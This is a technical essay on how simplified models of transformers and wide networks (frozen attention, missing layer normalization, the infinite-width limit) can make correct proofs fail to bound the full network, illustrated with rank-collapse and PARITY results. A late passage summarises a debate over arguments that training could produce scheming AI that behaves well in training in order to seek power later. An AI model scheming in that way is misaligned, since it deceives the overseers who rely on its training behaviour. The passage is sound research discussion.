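# When simplifying assumptions in toy models make safety guarantees bound the wrong quantity

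## What a guarantee bounds, and how a simplification changes it

A guarantee is a proved statement that some quantity of a system stays within a bound for every input, or every distribution of inputs, in a stated set. AI safety researchers want guarantees for neural networks because a proof covers the whole set, including inputs that nobody thought to test. For example, an image classifier can label every test picture correctly and still fail on a copy of one with noise too faint to see.

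Trained networks are hard to prove things about, so theorists usually work on smaller models. For example, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traces how a small network learns from examples in its prompt. The equations for the full circuit are "analytically intractable", so the paper analyzes a reduced network with only attention layers instead. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (2026) proves its result for a one-layer network and lists that restriction as a limitation, along with its other assumptions about model and data.

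A proof about a simplified model can be correct, but a reader who applies its bound to the network people run may be wrong, because the part left out may produce the behaviour that matters. Below, "full model" means the system as people run it, "simplified model" means the one the proof is about, and "excluded component" means whatever the proof removes, holds constant or idealizes.

### How a transformer computes its output

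Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces, at each position, a score for every token that might come next. An embedding table first turns each token into a vector of d numbers, to which the model adds information about position. From there on each position carries a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as two additions, where h is the stream on entry:

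h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The final residual stream equals the embedding plus everything the layers have added. This additive structure is a major reason researchers think they can decompose transformers into components.

The attention layer, Attn, moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel and add their outputs separately. Inside a head, learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The score that links position i to an earlier position j is the dot product of query and key, scaled by the key's dimension:

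s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d_key

The softmax function exponentiates the scores for position i and divides each exponential by the sum of them all. The resulting positive weights add up to one and form the attention pattern. The head then averages the values with these weights and multiplies the average by an output matrix.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) separates an attention head's computation into two parts. The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which sets how much weight each earlier position gets. The value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which sets what the head copies from each position it attends to. With the attention weights held fixed, the head is a linear function of its input, so all of its nonlinearity comes from computing those weights.

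The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix. The textbook choice for this function is the ReLU, max(0, x).

The two additions above omit a step, layer normalization. Barez and colleagues drop it from their notation, and Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, keep it out of their basic definition and give it a section of its own. In a typical language model it acts on the residual stream before each layer uses it. For a vector x with entries x₁ to x_d, the formula is:

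μ = (1/d) Σ xᵢ  and  σ² = (1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)²

LN(x)ᵢ = γᵢ (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + βᵢ

Here γ and β are learned, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The centring, γ and β can be merged exactly into the neighbouring matrices, but the division cannot, because σ depends on x. For example, the vector (3, 1) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so it becomes (1, −1) when γ is 1, β is 0 and ε is ignored. Doubling the vector to (6, 2) gives the same result, whereas keeping σ fixed at 1 would give (2, −2). Elhage and colleagues ignore layer normalization because it merges into adjacent weights "up to a variable scaling", but no fixed matrix can reproduce that scaling.

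After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### Guarantees and the transfer inequality

A guarantee has the form Q(M, x) ≤ b or Q(M, x) ≥ b for every input x in a set X, where Q(M, x) is the quantity of interest when model M runs on x.

Published guarantees fill in this form very differently. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, look for a distance within which no change to an input alters the predicted class. If the network can amplify a change to its input by at most a factor L (its Lipschitz constant), then the top score's lead over the runner-up, divided by √2·L, is such a distance, measured as Euclidean distance. This is a certificate, meaning a computed bound, backed by a proof, on what one particular trained network can do.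 Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead bound an average, proving that a trained transformer's expected accuracy over a whole distribution of inputs is at least b. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want the most ambitious version, a proof that an AI system satisfies a safety specification relative to a model of the world. Their definition therefore includes a simplification, and they accept an incomplete world model as long as its level of detail suits the specification and the context of use.

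Now let F be the full model and S the simplified one. Suppose a proof shows Q(S, x) ≤ b on X, and suppose also that |Q(F, x) − Q(S, x)| ≤ g on X. Then for every x in X:

Q(F, x) ≤ Q(S, x) + g ≤ b + g

Similarly, a lower bound b on the simplified model becomes b − g on the full one. The smallest g that works is the transfer gap. The difficulty is in bounding g. Without that bound, even a careful proof of a small b places no limit on Q(F, x).

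The bound on g has to hold on the same inputs as b. If the guarantee covers every input, g has to be bounded in the worst case, since the average gap is little evidence of the gap on the input that breaks the model. If the guarantee is about which token or class ranks first, a gap of g in each logit counts twice, because the winner may lose g while the runner-up gains g. The simplified model's winner is therefore guaranteed to win in the original model only if it leads by more than 2g.

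Work on circuits, the small subgraphs of a network that interpretability researchers extract to explain a behaviour, shows how much the worst case matters. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) require a circuit's output to stay within a tolerance δ of the full network's output over a continuous region of inputs, which is a bound on g in the terms used here. They extracted some circuits from small vision models by checking agreement on sampled inputs, and others by proving it over the region. The circuits that passed the sampled check met the tolerance throughout the region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The proved circuits met it in every case and had only slightly more components, but the proofs took from minutes to most of an hour, while sampling took under a second.

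A bound on g is therefore a guarantee about two networks at once, and proving it needs its own methods. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) explain why in *ReluDiff*, using the functions 2.1x and 2x for x between −1 and 1. Bounding each function separately and subtracting the ranges gives a difference of up to 4.1. The true difference is 0.1x, which never exceeds 0.1. The separate bounds ignore that both functions receive the same x. In real networks, this makes the bounds so loose that the two existing verifiers they tried could not prove that a network equals itself. ReluDiff avoids this problem by pairing corresponding neurons and tracking their differences layer by layer. It proved 745 of 842 properties, while no competing tool proved more than 413. *QEBVerif* (2022) applies the same idea to a network and its quantized version, in which low-precision numbers replace the original weights.

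### Relaxations and substitutions

Four simplifications recur in the literature. Freezing attention means computing the attention pattern on one input and treating it as a constant, as researchers do when they draw attribution graphs of a language model's computation. Researchers also remove layer normalization, or fix its standard deviation σ at the value from one input. Linearization replaces a function with its tangent at one point. The infinite-width limit lets the number of neurons in each layer grow without bound, which makes training mathematically tractable and gives rise to the neural tangent kernel.

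A simplification's effect on a guarantee depends on whether the simplification is a relaxation or a substitution. A relaxation contains every behaviour of the full model, so any bound on it also holds for the full model. A substitution replaces the full model with a different one, and the bound carries over only when combined with a bound on g.

A single ReLU shows the difference between enclosing a function and approximating it. For inputs between −1 and 1, its graph lies inside the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). A proof that holds for every point in the triangle therefore holds for the real output, and many verifiers build such enclosures for a whole network. The tangent at x = 0.5, the line y = x, is only an approximation. It matches the ReLU for all positive inputs, but at x = −1 it gives −1 where the ReLU gives 0. The largest gap over this range, g, is therefore 1,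 which equals the ReLU's largest output.

The triangle is a loose relaxation because it also contains outputs that no real input produces. If one of those outputs violates the property, the proof attempt fails, even though the network itself may satisfy the property. Brau and colleagues allow for this in their definition of a verifier, which may return "unknown". When a relaxation fails, the user knows they have no guarantee, but an unexamined substitution can mislead them because it still produces a proved number that looks like a guarantee.

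How a component is simplified can determine whether a bound holds for the real network. Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by ablation, which substitutes zero or an average value for the parts the explanation does not cover, and check whether the behaviour survives. Gross and colleagues instead set the unexplained parts to whatever values hurt performance most, which they call pessimal ablation. A lower bound on performance under pessimal ablation also holds for the real network, whatever the unexplained parts do.

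### An example with two values

Suppose a head draws on two earlier positions whose values are +1 and −1 (single numbers here instead of vectors), with weights 0.9 and 0.1. Its output is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Now suppose a change to the input moves each value by at most 0.1 while the weights stay frozen. In the worst case both values fall by 0.1 and the output is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (−1.1) = 0.7, so the frozen head's output is provably at least 0.7.

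In the full head, the same change to the input also affects the queries and keys. If it flips the attention weights to 0.1 and 0.9, the output is about −0.8, or −0.9 with the worst values, so its sign has changed. The proof is correct, but it bounds the OV circuit's output under an attention pattern that no longer applies.

If the weight on the first position becomes a, the full output differs from the frozen one by (a − 0.9) times the difference between the two values. That difference is at most 2.2, so with the flip the gap g is 0.8 × 2.2 = 1.76, and the transferred bound is 0.7 − 1.76 = −1.06. This bound is valid, but it doesn't guarantee a positive output.

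A better bound needs a limit on how far the weights can move. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) shows that they move at most half as far as the scores do. If the input change moves each score by at most 0.1, each weight moves by at most 0.05, so g is at most 0.05 × 2.2 = 0.11 and the full head stays above 0.59. (The exact minimum is about 0.66.) The guarantee is somewhat weaker than before, but it now applies to the full head.

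Whether the flip can happen then depends on the scores. The difference between the two scores has to go from about 2.2 to −2.2, and nothing in general prevents a small input change from causing that. A score is a product of two vectors that both depend on the input, so its sensitivity grows with their length. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 theorem by Kim and colleagues that standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Layer normalization limits the length of the vectors that enter a head, but it adds its own sensitivity, since dividing by a standard deviation of 0.01 magnifies a change about a hundredfold.

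### Three ways a correct proof can miss

In the two-value head example, the proof is about the frozen head, which has the same value and output matrices as the full head but computes a different function. Much work on toy transformers also studies a different network from the full model, as researchers often acknowledge. Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers and no MLPs, contrasted them with GPT-3, which has 96 layers, and described the missing MLPs as a major weakness.

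A proof can also bound the wrong quantity even when it is about the right network. Brau and colleagues stress that a robustness certificate covers only stability and leaves open whether the predicted class is the right one. When a network misclassifies an input by a wide margin, the certificate guarantees the same mistake for every nearby input. Bounding g does not fix this, because the proof is already about the full model. Barez and colleagues describe a related limit in interpretability, where a correct and causally tested account of a mechanism does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour.

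Finally, a bound can become vacuous once it accounts for the excluded component or the error from leaving it out. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) uses a theorem, checked in the proof assistant Lean, to bound the difference between a transformer and a version with some blocks replaced. The theorem multiplies each replaced block's error by the Lipschitz constants of all later blocks and adds up the results. This is the right kind of statement about g. Andric applied it to TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters and 22 blocks. For the five blocks listed, the errors were small, between 0.002 and 0.04, but the Lipschitz bounds ran from about 160,000 to 600,000. If the other blocks are similar, the first block's error alone contributes more than 10¹⁰⁰ to the total, while the largest deviation observed was about 2.13. The theorem also requires the per-block errors to hold for all inputs,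 but they were measured on only a handful of prompts, so the resulting bound is not guaranteed for the model in general.

Gross and colleagues ran into the same problem on a far smaller scale. Their transformers have one layer and one head, pick the largest of four numbers, and are right 99.92% of the time on average. Running a model on every possible input proves its exact accuracy. A shorter proof, which uses the split into QK and OV circuits, still guarantees about 95% accuracy. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the model with simple approximations and assume that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way. The best of these guarantee about 70%, and the worst 0.0003%. All of the bounds are sound. These models have no MLPs or layer normalization, each of which would add more error terms.

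Each kind of evidence about transfer gaps leaves a different part of g unmeasured. A theorem holds for every model that meets its assumptions, but how far those assumptions are from any trained network is usually unknown. A certificate covers one trained network only on a stated region of inputs, and it often doesn't account for changes that engineers made to the network so that a verifier could handle it. Experiments on trained models measure the gap directly, but only on sampled inputs, so the worst case can be much larger than anything they record. In a case study, researchers examine a large language model in great detail on a few prompts, so the gap on nearly all other prompts remains unknown.

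## Theorems about simplified transformers that change when a component is restored

Theorists can learn how much an excluded component matters by putting it back and redoing the proof. They have done this for two well-known results about transformers. The first concerns how similar the vectors at different positions become in a deep network, and the second concerns how strongly a single input symbol can affect the output.

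### Rank collapse in networks made only of attention

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied a transformer with only attention layers. It has no MLPs, layer normalization or skip connections (the additions that form the residual stream), so each layer overwrites the vectors it receives. They proved that the vectors at all positions can then become almost identical within a few layers. Researchers call this effect rank collapse because the matrix with one row per token has rank one when its rows are identical.

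To measure it, take the single vector x that comes closest to all the rows at once and subtract it from each row. The remainder is the residual:

res(X) = X − 1xᵀ

Here 1 is a column of ones. The residual is zero exactly when all tokens have the same vector. Its size, ‖res(X)‖, is the geometric mean of two numbers, the largest absolute row sum and the largest absolute column sum. For a network of L layers with one head each, the theorem states:

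‖res(output)‖ ≤ c^((3^L − 1)/2) · ‖res(X)‖^(3^L), with c = 4β/√d_key

The constant β is an upper bound on the product of the norms of the query-key matrix and the value matrix in every layer. For a single layer the right-hand side is c‖res(X)‖³, so each layer cubes the bound on the residual, up to a constant. If c is 1 and the residual starts at 0.1, the bound is 10⁻³ after one layer, 10⁻⁹ after two and 10⁻²⁷ after three. The exponent grows exponentially with depth, hence the name "doubly exponential".

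The cube comes from the softmax. If X is written as 1xᵀ + R, every token is the shared vector x plus its own deviation, and the score between two positions expands into four terms. Adding the same amount to all of one position's scores doesn't change its softmax, so the two terms where the key side is just x drop out. The third term pairs the shared query with each key's deviation, so it is the same for every attending position. With this term alone, every position would use the same attention pattern and compute the same average, and the tokens would become identical in one step. Only the fourth term, a product of two deviations, makes the patterns differ, by an amount of order ‖R‖². The patterns are applied to vectors that differ by order ‖R‖, so the outputs differ by order ‖R‖³.

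With H heads per layer, c is multiplied by H. Dong and colleagues prove this by writing the output as a sum over paths, each of which takes one head from each layer, and showing that every path collapses.

The bound shrinks with depth only if the starting residual is below 1/√c. With c equal to 1 and a starting residual of 2, it grows to 8 and then 512, which is too large to constrain the residual. The proof therefore guarantees collapse only for inputs whose tokens are already fairly similar, although Dong and colleagues observed collapse much more widely in experiments.

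### Restoring skip connections and MLPs

Skip connections let a path bypass any layer. One path bypasses every layer and carries the input to the output unchanged, so its residual does not shrink. This makes the upper bound too large to be useful, and Dong and colleagues proved a lower bound instead. For infinitely many settings of the weights, the residual never falls below its starting value, however deep the network is. Their simplest example sets every value matrix to zero, so the attention layers do nothing. This shows that the collapse theorem fails for networks with skip connections, but not what happens with typical weights. They left a tight lower bound as an open problem.

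*Lambda-Skip Connections* (Arangath Joseph, Zeilinger and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the skipped input by a strength λ, keeps layer normalization, and proves that the squared distance from collapse after K layers is at least a^K times its initial value. The number a depends on λ and the weights and is always below 1, so this lower bound still falls by a constant factor per layer, though far more slowly than in doubly exponential collapse. The theorem also requires the initial distance to exceed a threshold that rises with the number of layers.

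Restoring the MLPs changes the theorem less. It multiplies c by the MLPs' Lipschitz constant, which weakens the bound but keeps its doubly exponential form.

### The argument that layer normalization "plays no role"

Dong and colleagues also concluded that layer normalization "plays no role" in mitigating collapse. For one head without biases, the output of an attention layer is P X W, where P holds the attention patterns and W combines the value and output matrices. They wrote the division by standard deviations as a diagonal matrix on the right, P X W D⁻¹, and absorbed D⁻¹ into W. They argued that this leaves the form of the expression unchanged, with new weights W D⁻¹, and that multiplying from the right cannot raise a matrix's rank.

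The argument for merging layer normalization into the weights fails because it puts the diagonal matrix D⁻¹ on the wrong side, as Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*. Each token is a row with its own standard deviation, and scaling rows requires multiplying from the left, which gives D⁻¹ P X W. D⁻¹ then cannot merge with W, and instead rescales the rows of P so that they no longer sum to one. Even if the merge worked, the proof would have a gap, because the theorem needs a β that is fixed in advance. The new weights W D⁻¹ depend on the input, as the original paper notes, and could become very large when a standard deviation is small.

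The appeal to rank has a separate problem. Multiplying from the left cannot raise the rank either, but the collapse theorem is about the distance from rank one, which can grow. Suppose two tokens have the vectors (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01), which are about 0.014 apart. Wu and colleagues use a version of layer normalization that skips the centring and scales each vector to length 1, much like the variant in many current language models. It turns the two vectors into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 1.41 apart. The rank is still 2, but the distance has grown a hundredfold.

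Their counterexample also has two tokens in two dimensions. The first token attends only to itself, and the second attends equally to both. The value matrix sends (a, b) to (a, wa + b), with w above 1. With w = 2, for example, the first token's direction tends to (0, 1) or (0, −1), depending on where it starts. If it has settled at (0, 1) while the second token is at (−0.5, −0.866), the value matrix leaves the first vector unchanged and sends the second to (−0.5, −1.866). Their average is (−0.25, −0.433), which is half the second token's original vector.

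Layer normalization restores the length, so the second token stays in place, 150 degrees from the first, through any number of layers. Without layer normalization, the shortened vector enters the next layer, where the pull of the first token is relatively stronger. The second token moves to about (−0.125, 0.03) and eventually converges to (0, 1), where the two tokens coincide. The example does not depend on one special input, because once the first token has settled, an arc of starting positions leads the second token to the same stable point.

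Wu and colleagues generalize this to any number of tokens and dimensions. They construct weights for which attention with layer normalization has equilibria of every rank, from one up to the smaller of the number of tokens and the dimension, and prove that the tokens do not converge to rank one for a set of inputs with positive volume. Their proof does not establish that inputs reach the high-rank equilibria, and in simulations the regions that lead to them were relatively small. Whether layer normalization prevents collapse depends on the value matrices. Wu and colleagues also prove that if every value matrix is orthogonal, meaning it only rotates or reflects, the tokens still collapse exponentially with layer normalization, under mild conditions.

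### Exact rank and distance from rank one

A more recent theorem seems to support the original claim. Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, proves that layer normalization is "rank-neutral". Under certain conditions, applying it once does not change the affine rank of the token vectors, which is the dimension of the smallest flat space (a line, a plane and so on) that contains them all. If the learned shift is zero, it also preserves the ordinary matrix rank.

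This does not conflict with the counterexamples, because Cirrincione tracks exact rank across one normalization step, while Wu and colleagues track distance from rank one over many layers. Normalizing the pair (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01), for example, leaves its rank unchanged but increases its distance from rank one. Cirrincione draws the same distinction in a remark, but also concludes that layer normalization does nothing to mitigate rank collapse. That conclusion holds only if "collapse" refers to exact rank. Exact rank is a poor measure of collapse because, as Arangath Joseph and colleagues observe, the output matrix has full rank with probability one at any finite depth, even when its rows are almost identical.

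The conditions of the neutrality theorem are also more restrictive than they look. With n tokens in d dimensions, one condition excludes every X of rank d and another excludes every centred X of rank n, so at least one fails whenever X has full rank. The core of the result still holds, because dividing the rows of a matrix by positive numbers never changes its rank.

### How much one input symbol can matter

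Hahn (2019) showed in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that changing one symbol in an input of length n changes the output of a transformer with ordinary softmax attention by at most a constant divided by n.

With fixed weights and bounded input vectors, every attention score lies between −A and A for some A that does not depend on n. No position can then receive an attention weight above e^(2A)/n. If A is 1 and n is 1,000, the limit is about 0.0074. Changing a symbol may alter the vector at its own position a lot, but the other positions give it so little weight that their vectors move only by order 1/n. In the next layer, a head averages over many vectors that have moved slightly and one that has moved a lot but carries little weight, so its output again moves by order 1/n. The MLPs amplify a change by at most a factor of their Lipschitz constant. After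 a fixed number of layers, the change at every other position is therefore still at most a constant times 1/n, though the constant may be large.

This matters for PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Flipping any single bit reverses the correct answer, but in a long string it barely changes the model's output probability. At best, the model can put one string slightly above one half and the other slightly below. As strings get longer, its cross-entropy, which measures how much probability it gives to correct answers, therefore approaches 1 bit per string, the same as for guessing.

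Hahn's bound limits confidence and leaves accuracy open. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, showed this by constructing a transformer that classifies PARITY correctly at every length. It has two layers and at first no layer normalization:

- A head in the first layer attends equally to all positions, which yields k/n, where k is the number of 1s. It also yields 1/n.
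- Each position i already has i/n in its position vector. The first MLP combines three ReLUs to compute a value that is 1/n at position k and zero at every other position.
- In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The difference between their outputs is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

For even n, the final logit is ±2 tanh(c)/n², where c is a positive constant in the construction. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, the model gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.5000004. The probability is always above 0.5, so the model classifies every input correctly, but its cross-entropy still approaches 1 bit as n grows, as Hahn's bound requires.

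The construction depends on averaging over many positions. Hahn proved a stronger limit for hard attention, in which each head reads only the highest-scoring position. Fixing a small fraction of the input bits can draw every head's attention to those bits, leaving the output dependent on only a bounded number of the others, so no hard-attention transformer computes PARITY on long strings, whatever its MLPs do. Anyone who treats softmax attention as hard attention because trained heads often focus on a few positions would wrongly conclude that softmax transformers can't compute PARITY.

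### Layer normalization and confidence

Chiang and Cholak then restored layer normalization, which also removed the limit on confidence. They add a layer that places the logit s in one coordinate, −s in another and zero in the rest. With d coordinates, this vector has mean zero and standard deviation |s|·√(2/d). Dividing by the standard deviation gives ±√(d/2) in the first coordinate, however small s is. With 18 coordinates, for example, the result is always 3 or −3. The output layer can multiply this by any constant, so the cross-entropy can be made arbitrarily close to zero at every length.

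Hahn's lemma is still correct, but it assumes that every function applied at a single position has a finite Lipschitz constant. Layer normalization without the small constant ε violates this assumption because it can magnify a tiny vector without limit.

However, this version of layer normalization is itself a simplification, because it omits the ε that every implementation Chiang and Cholak knew of includes. A positive ε caps the magnification at about 1/√ε (roughly 316 for ε = 0.00001), so Hahn's 1/n bound returns in the limit of long inputs, with a larger constant. Several normalization steps can multiply that constant many times over, so the bound may restrict very little at the lengths people use. In Chiang and Cholak's experiments with a positive ε, cross-entropy was lower than without layer normalization but still grew with length.

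Chiang and Cholak avoided the lemma's conclusion in another way, by dropping its assumption that attention scores are bounded. They studied FIRST, the task of checking whether a string starts with a 1, which only requires attending to one position. As the string grows, the other positions together take more of the attention weight. Multiplying the scores by log n, where n is the string's length, counteracts this. It helped trained models generalize to longer strings and also helped in machine translation.

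### Choices that leave the results unchanged

Some simplifications are harmless. For example, Chiang and Cholak's PARITY transformer classifies correctly with or without layer normalization. The version with layer normalization stores every value together with its negative, so the mean is always zero, and the remaining rescaling never changes the sign of the answer. Layer normalization therefore has no effect on this model's accuracy, although it does determine how confident the model can be.

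Yang and colleagues recommend a similar encoding for people who program transformers by hand. They represent "false" as the pair (+1, −1) and "true" as (−1, +1). A vector made only of such pairs has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 whatever the truth values are, so layer normalization with its default settings returns it unchanged, apart from the effect of ε. The transfer gap is therefore essentially zero, and a proof that omits layer normalization still holds when that component is restored.

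Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, compare several choices systematically. They study transformers that receive extra filler symbols after the input, which give them more positions to compute in. Provided each position can store enough bits to tell the positions apart, the following picture emerges:

| Choice | Effect on what padded transformers can compute |
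|---|---|
| Softmax attention or equal averaging over the top-scoring positions | None |
| Width of the vectors | None |
| Number of digits per value, fixed or growing with input length | Growing precision adds the ability to count |
| Number of layers, fixed or growing with input length | More depth adds power |

With a fixed number of layers and fixed precision, these models match AC⁰, the problems that constant-depth circuits with a polynomial number of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve. If precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, they match TC⁰, which adds gates that test whether at least a set number of their inputs are on. PARITY is in TC⁰ but not in AC⁰. This fits Chiang and Cholak's construction, which stores numbers such as 1/n and so needs more digits for longer strings.

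Svete and colleagues' finding about attention does not contradict Hahn's result for hard attention, because their hard heads average over ties, while Hahn's pick a single position. They do not vary layer normalization.

### What training finds

Most of these results concern hand-chosen weights. They prove that a component can change what a transformer can do, but a trained network may never reach such weights. For example, Chiang and Cholak found that transformers do not learn PARITY in practice, even though weights that solve it exist.

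Whether the weights are random or trained also matters for rank collapse. Wu and colleagues found that layer normalization alone kept tokens well apart in randomly initialized attention networks, while in trained ones it helped in combination with other components. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (Kalvakolanu, 2026), a small study, compressed the attention weights to an eighth of their singular directions and measured the effective rank of the token vectors, roughly the number of directions they make substantial use of. Compression raised the final effective rank from about 17 to 40 in a randomly initialized eight-layer network, but lowered the effective rank at layer 8 from 4.2 to 3.6 in the trained language model GPT-2. The test on trained models used only a small set of sentences, but the reversal is a reason for caution about extending conclusions from random weights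 to trained ones.

A model can also learn to use layer normalization through training. In *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method*, Wu, Zhang and Cao (2026) train a model to find the leading principal component of a data matrix X, which is roughly the direction in which the data are most spread out. The power method finds this direction by repeatedly multiplying a vector by XXᵀ and rescaling it to length 1. They prove that gradient descent on a looped attention layer with layer normalization converges to exactly this procedure, although the training objective rewards only the final answer.

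Without layer normalization, the layer cannot learn even one step of the power method exactly, even when trained on that step. Because of the skip connection, its output is a + γXXᵀa, where γ is learned. A huge γ would make the unwanted a negligible, but it would also make the output far too long, so γ settles at a finite value. Layer normalization rescales the output, so γ can grow without limit. With a finite γ, the looped model approaches the answer more slowly. If the two largest eigenvalues of XXᵀ are 4 and 2 and γ settles at 0.5, each loop eventually shrinks the error to two thirds of its previous size, compared with one half for the power method. The proof covers attention without softmax, training data with no preferred direction, and a specially chosen initialization.

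## Theorems in the infinite-width limit, and what training adds

Theorems about training are hard to prove because gradient descent changes all of a network's weights at once, and the effect of each weight depends on the others. Theorists can avoid much of this difficulty by letting the layers grow infinitely wide. Under the usual scaling of the weights, a very wide network behaves almost like a linear model throughout training. Linear models are easy to analyze, but the hidden layers of this simplified model learn nothing.

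### From a wide network to a fixed kernel

Write f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x with weights θ, and θ₀ for the random initial weights. Linearizing the network in its weights gives:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how much the output changes per unit change in each weight. It is a fixed vector for each input, so the right-hand side is linear in the weights, though still nonlinear in x. (Influence functions, which estimate how much a training example contributed to a model's behaviour, use a similar expansion around the trained weights.)

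A very small network is enough to see why width makes this approximation accurate. It takes one number as input, has n hidden units with no nonlinearity, and outputs one number:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ aᵢ wᵢ x

The hidden features are the values wᵢx. Suppose every weight starts at a size of about 1 and moves by a small amount δ in the direction that helps. Each move changes the output by about δ/√n, so n moves change it by about δ√n. To change the output by 1, each weight needs to move by only about 1/√n. The linear approximation leaves out the products of the changes in aᵢ and wᵢ. There are n of these products, each of size δ²/√n, so with δ = 1/√n their total is about 1/√n, which vanishes as the network gets wider. Similar counting works for deeper networks with nonlinearities, although the proofs are much longer.

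Now train the linearized network on examples (xⱼ, yⱼ) with squared error and very small steps. Its output on any input x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

K is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. In the infinite-width limit, K doesn't depend on which random weights the network started from and stays constant during training.

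If the matrix of K values on the training inputs has a smallest eigenvalue λ above zero, the training errors shrink at least as fast as e^(−λt). Gradient descent then reaches zero training loss, even though the original network's loss is not convex in its weights. There is also a formula for the trained network, where X and y are the training inputs and labels and f₀ is the initial network:

f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

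This is kernel regression. The prediction on a new input depends on its similarity to the training inputs, and the architecture fixes that similarity before training starts.

The kernel model replaces the actual finite network, so applying its conclusions to that network requires a bound on the transfer gap between them. Theorists have proved such bounds, but the proofs typically require the network's width to grow as a power of the number of training examples.

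### Infinite-width limits in which features change

Researchers call training in this regime "lazy" because the hidden features barely move. How far they move depends on the factor 1/√n in front of the sum as well as on the width. Solving the small network above exactly shows this, assuming one training example, x = 1 and y = 1, an initial output of zero, and squared weights that initially average 1 in each layer. During training, every sum aᵢ + wᵢ grows by the same factor e^s, and every difference aᵢ − wᵢ shrinks by that factor. The output reaches 1 when √n · sinh(2s) = 1, so s is smaller in wider networks. If the factor in front of the sum is 1/n instead, the condition becomes sinh(2s) = 1, and s no longer depends on the width.

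| Width n | Movement of hidden features, factor 1/√n | Change in kernel, factor 1/√n | Movement of hidden features, factor 1/n | Change in kernel, factor 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12% | 3% | 47% | 41% |
| 256 | 3% | 0.2% | 47% | 41% |
| 65,536 | 0.2% | 0.0008% | 47% | 41% |

Movement here is the typical change in a hidden feature relative to its typical starting size. Both versions fit the training example perfectly.

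The 1/n version is the mean-field scaling. The output is an average over hidden units, so changing it requires the units to move by an amount that doesn't shrink as n grows, and the learning rate has to grow with n to keep training at the same speed. Theorists describe the limit by the distribution of hidden units, which shifts during training. The kernel changes too, so the convergence proof above does not apply, and the known convergence theorems need other assumptions.

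The maximal update parametrization does the same for deeper networks. It sets each layer's initial weights and learning rate so that features in every layer change by a fixed amount however wide the network is. With one hidden layer, it is the same as the mean-field scaling. Engineers also use it to tune learning rates on small models and reuse them on large ones.

"Infinite width" refers to several limits, and networks learn features in some of them but not in others. A theorem proved with a fixed kernel therefore gives little information about a wide model trained under a feature-learning scaling.

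### An alignment argument that treats training as a random draw

In one special case, a trained infinitely wide network has exactly the same distribution as a random network conditioned on fitting the training data. This happens when gradient descent trains only the last layer, with squared error and suitable random starting weights.

Some arguments about scheming, where a model behaves well in training to gain power later, use a looser version of this picture. Joe Carlsmith made a cautious argument of this kind in a 2023 report on scheming AIs. Many long-term goals would give a model a reason to behave well during training, but its developers intended comparatively few goals. If training selects only for good behaviour, a schemer seems a likely result unless there is some reason to expect otherwise.

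Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. Far more functions fit only the training data than fit both it and new data, yet trained networks usually do well on new data. The outcome depends on how likely training is to produce each kind of model, which counting the possibilities does not establish. Defenders of the argument can answer that training may favour schemers too, for instance because their goals can be simple, but that is a claim about training and needs its own evidence.

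The infinite-width theorem gives neither side much support, because it is exact only when the hidden features stay at their random initial values, and the two sides disagree about goals that a model would acquire by learning new features.

### Estimating a random network's average output

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, uses wide networks for a different purpose. It wants to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic, even when the event is too rare to appear in testing. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) solves a first version of this problem, which is to estimate the average of each of an MLP's outputs over all inputs, given its weights. The MLP has L hidden layers of n neurons each, its weights are independent random numbers with variance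 2/n, and its inputs are standard Gaussian noise.

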